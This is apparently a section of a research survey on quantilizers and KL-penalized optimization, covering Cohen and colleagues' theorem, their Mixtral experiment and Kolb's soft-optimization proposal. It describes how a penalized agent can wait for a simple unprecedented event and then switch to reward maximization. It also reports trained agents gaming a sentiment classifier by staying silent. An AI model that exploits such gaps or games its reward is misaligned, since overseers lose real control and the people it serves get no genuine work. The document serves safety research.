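### When the base model only imitates people

All of these penalties measure distance from a model, which is only an estimate of how people behave. Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between the model and people matters most for very capable agents. If people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a small probability because it cannot rule it out, then an agent identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from people.

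Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts almost optimal pursuit of the reward. If describing the event and the reward takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first until the event, because both fit the past data equally well. A penalized agent can therefore wait for an unprecedented event that is simple to describe and then switch to maximizing the reward, incurring a total penalty of about $\Delta$ bits however long it continues.

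More data about people helps very little. With more data, some events are no longer unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues state the argument for KL divergence, but it also applies to quantilizers. Suppose the imitator gives the switch to maximizing a probability of $2^{-\Delta}$, which is about one in a million when $\Delta$ is 20 bits. A quantilizer over whole policies may then choose the switch every time if its $q$ is no larger than that probability. Taylor's theorem still holds, but its bound is a multiple of the imitator's hidden cost, and the imitator is much more dangerous than the people it learned from.

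Cohen and colleagues looked for a weak form of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The model continued a conversation as the student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent's reward was a separate classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy, so they instead gave it a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

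The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral and which earned half of the maximum reward. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. In longer conversations, the agents with 20 nats were silent for an even larger share of their turns, although their budget per word was smaller.

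GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. A policy that goes silent, when the base model would do so with a probability of one in 22,000, diverges from the base model by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations goes that way, so the agents were probably further from people than from the model. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence was not simple by virtue of being optimal, and neither the model nor the training was strong enough to show the full effect.

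Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so an agent that stays close to it stays at least as close to people. A quantilizer would benefit in the same way, since capping its action probabilities relative to the imitator's would also cap them relative to people's. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, which Cohen and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their proposal.

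For an ordinary language model at a moderate $n$, the danger is smaller, and designers can partly measure it by sampling millions of answers and counting the harmful ones. This requires that they can recognize the harm and that the prompts resemble those the system will receive. The theorem concerns new situations, where this count is least informative.

### Descent from Taylor's work and resemblance to it

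Best-of-n does not appear to derive from the quantilizer. Gao and colleagues take the formula for its KL divergence from a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues on training models to summarize text, and *From Curiosity to Caution* credits the method to the same paper. Keeping the best of several drafts is also an obvious idea that someone could easily reach without knowing that it limits hidden cost.

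Researchers who study reward hacking cite Taylor's work mostly as a related approach. Gao and colleagues cite it, alongside Everitt and colleagues' paper, in a sentence about general ways to reduce overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also lists it in its references. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as "closely related" to KL regularization and cite Taylor, Everitt and Carey. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers and mild optimization as alternatives to their own method, citing both Taylor's paper and the 2016 agenda, although their bound applies directly to quantilizers.

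Kwa and colleagues do not cite Taylor. They describe their agent with a score threshold as a possible model of "a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions", which is close to how MIRI introduced the quantilizer in 2015. Like Mishra's team in 2017, they arrived at nearly the same rule while studying a different question.

The clearest descendant is a plan. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the AI Safety Camp, Benjamin Kolb sets out to train quantilizers with reinforcement learning and links to Taylor's paper. A pretrained language model would serve as the base distribution, and KL-penalized RLHF would be the baseline to beat. Kolb would weight each course of action $\tau$, with total reward $r_\tau$, by

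$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_\tau - b}{a}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. As $a$ approaches zero, the step becomes sharp and the agent draws only from actions with a reward of at least $b$, like a quantilizer. If $b$ is instead very high, the weight becomes proportional to $e^{r_\tau/a}$, which is the optimum under a KL penalty. The formula thus places quantilizing and ordinary RLHF in one family, and training could move gradually from a smooth rule, which is easier to learn, to a sharp one.

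Christiano raised the problem of training toward such a rule in 2015, when he asked how to build a quantilizer for tasks where drawing $1/q$ samples is impractical. Kolb identifies a further difficulty in environments with chance events. An agent that aims for trajectories that end above the threshold will act as if it could count on good luck, so it may take reckless risks. Existing algorithms correct for this in the KL-penalized case, but Kolb expects a quantilizer to need more complicated adjustments. The proposal reports no experiments.
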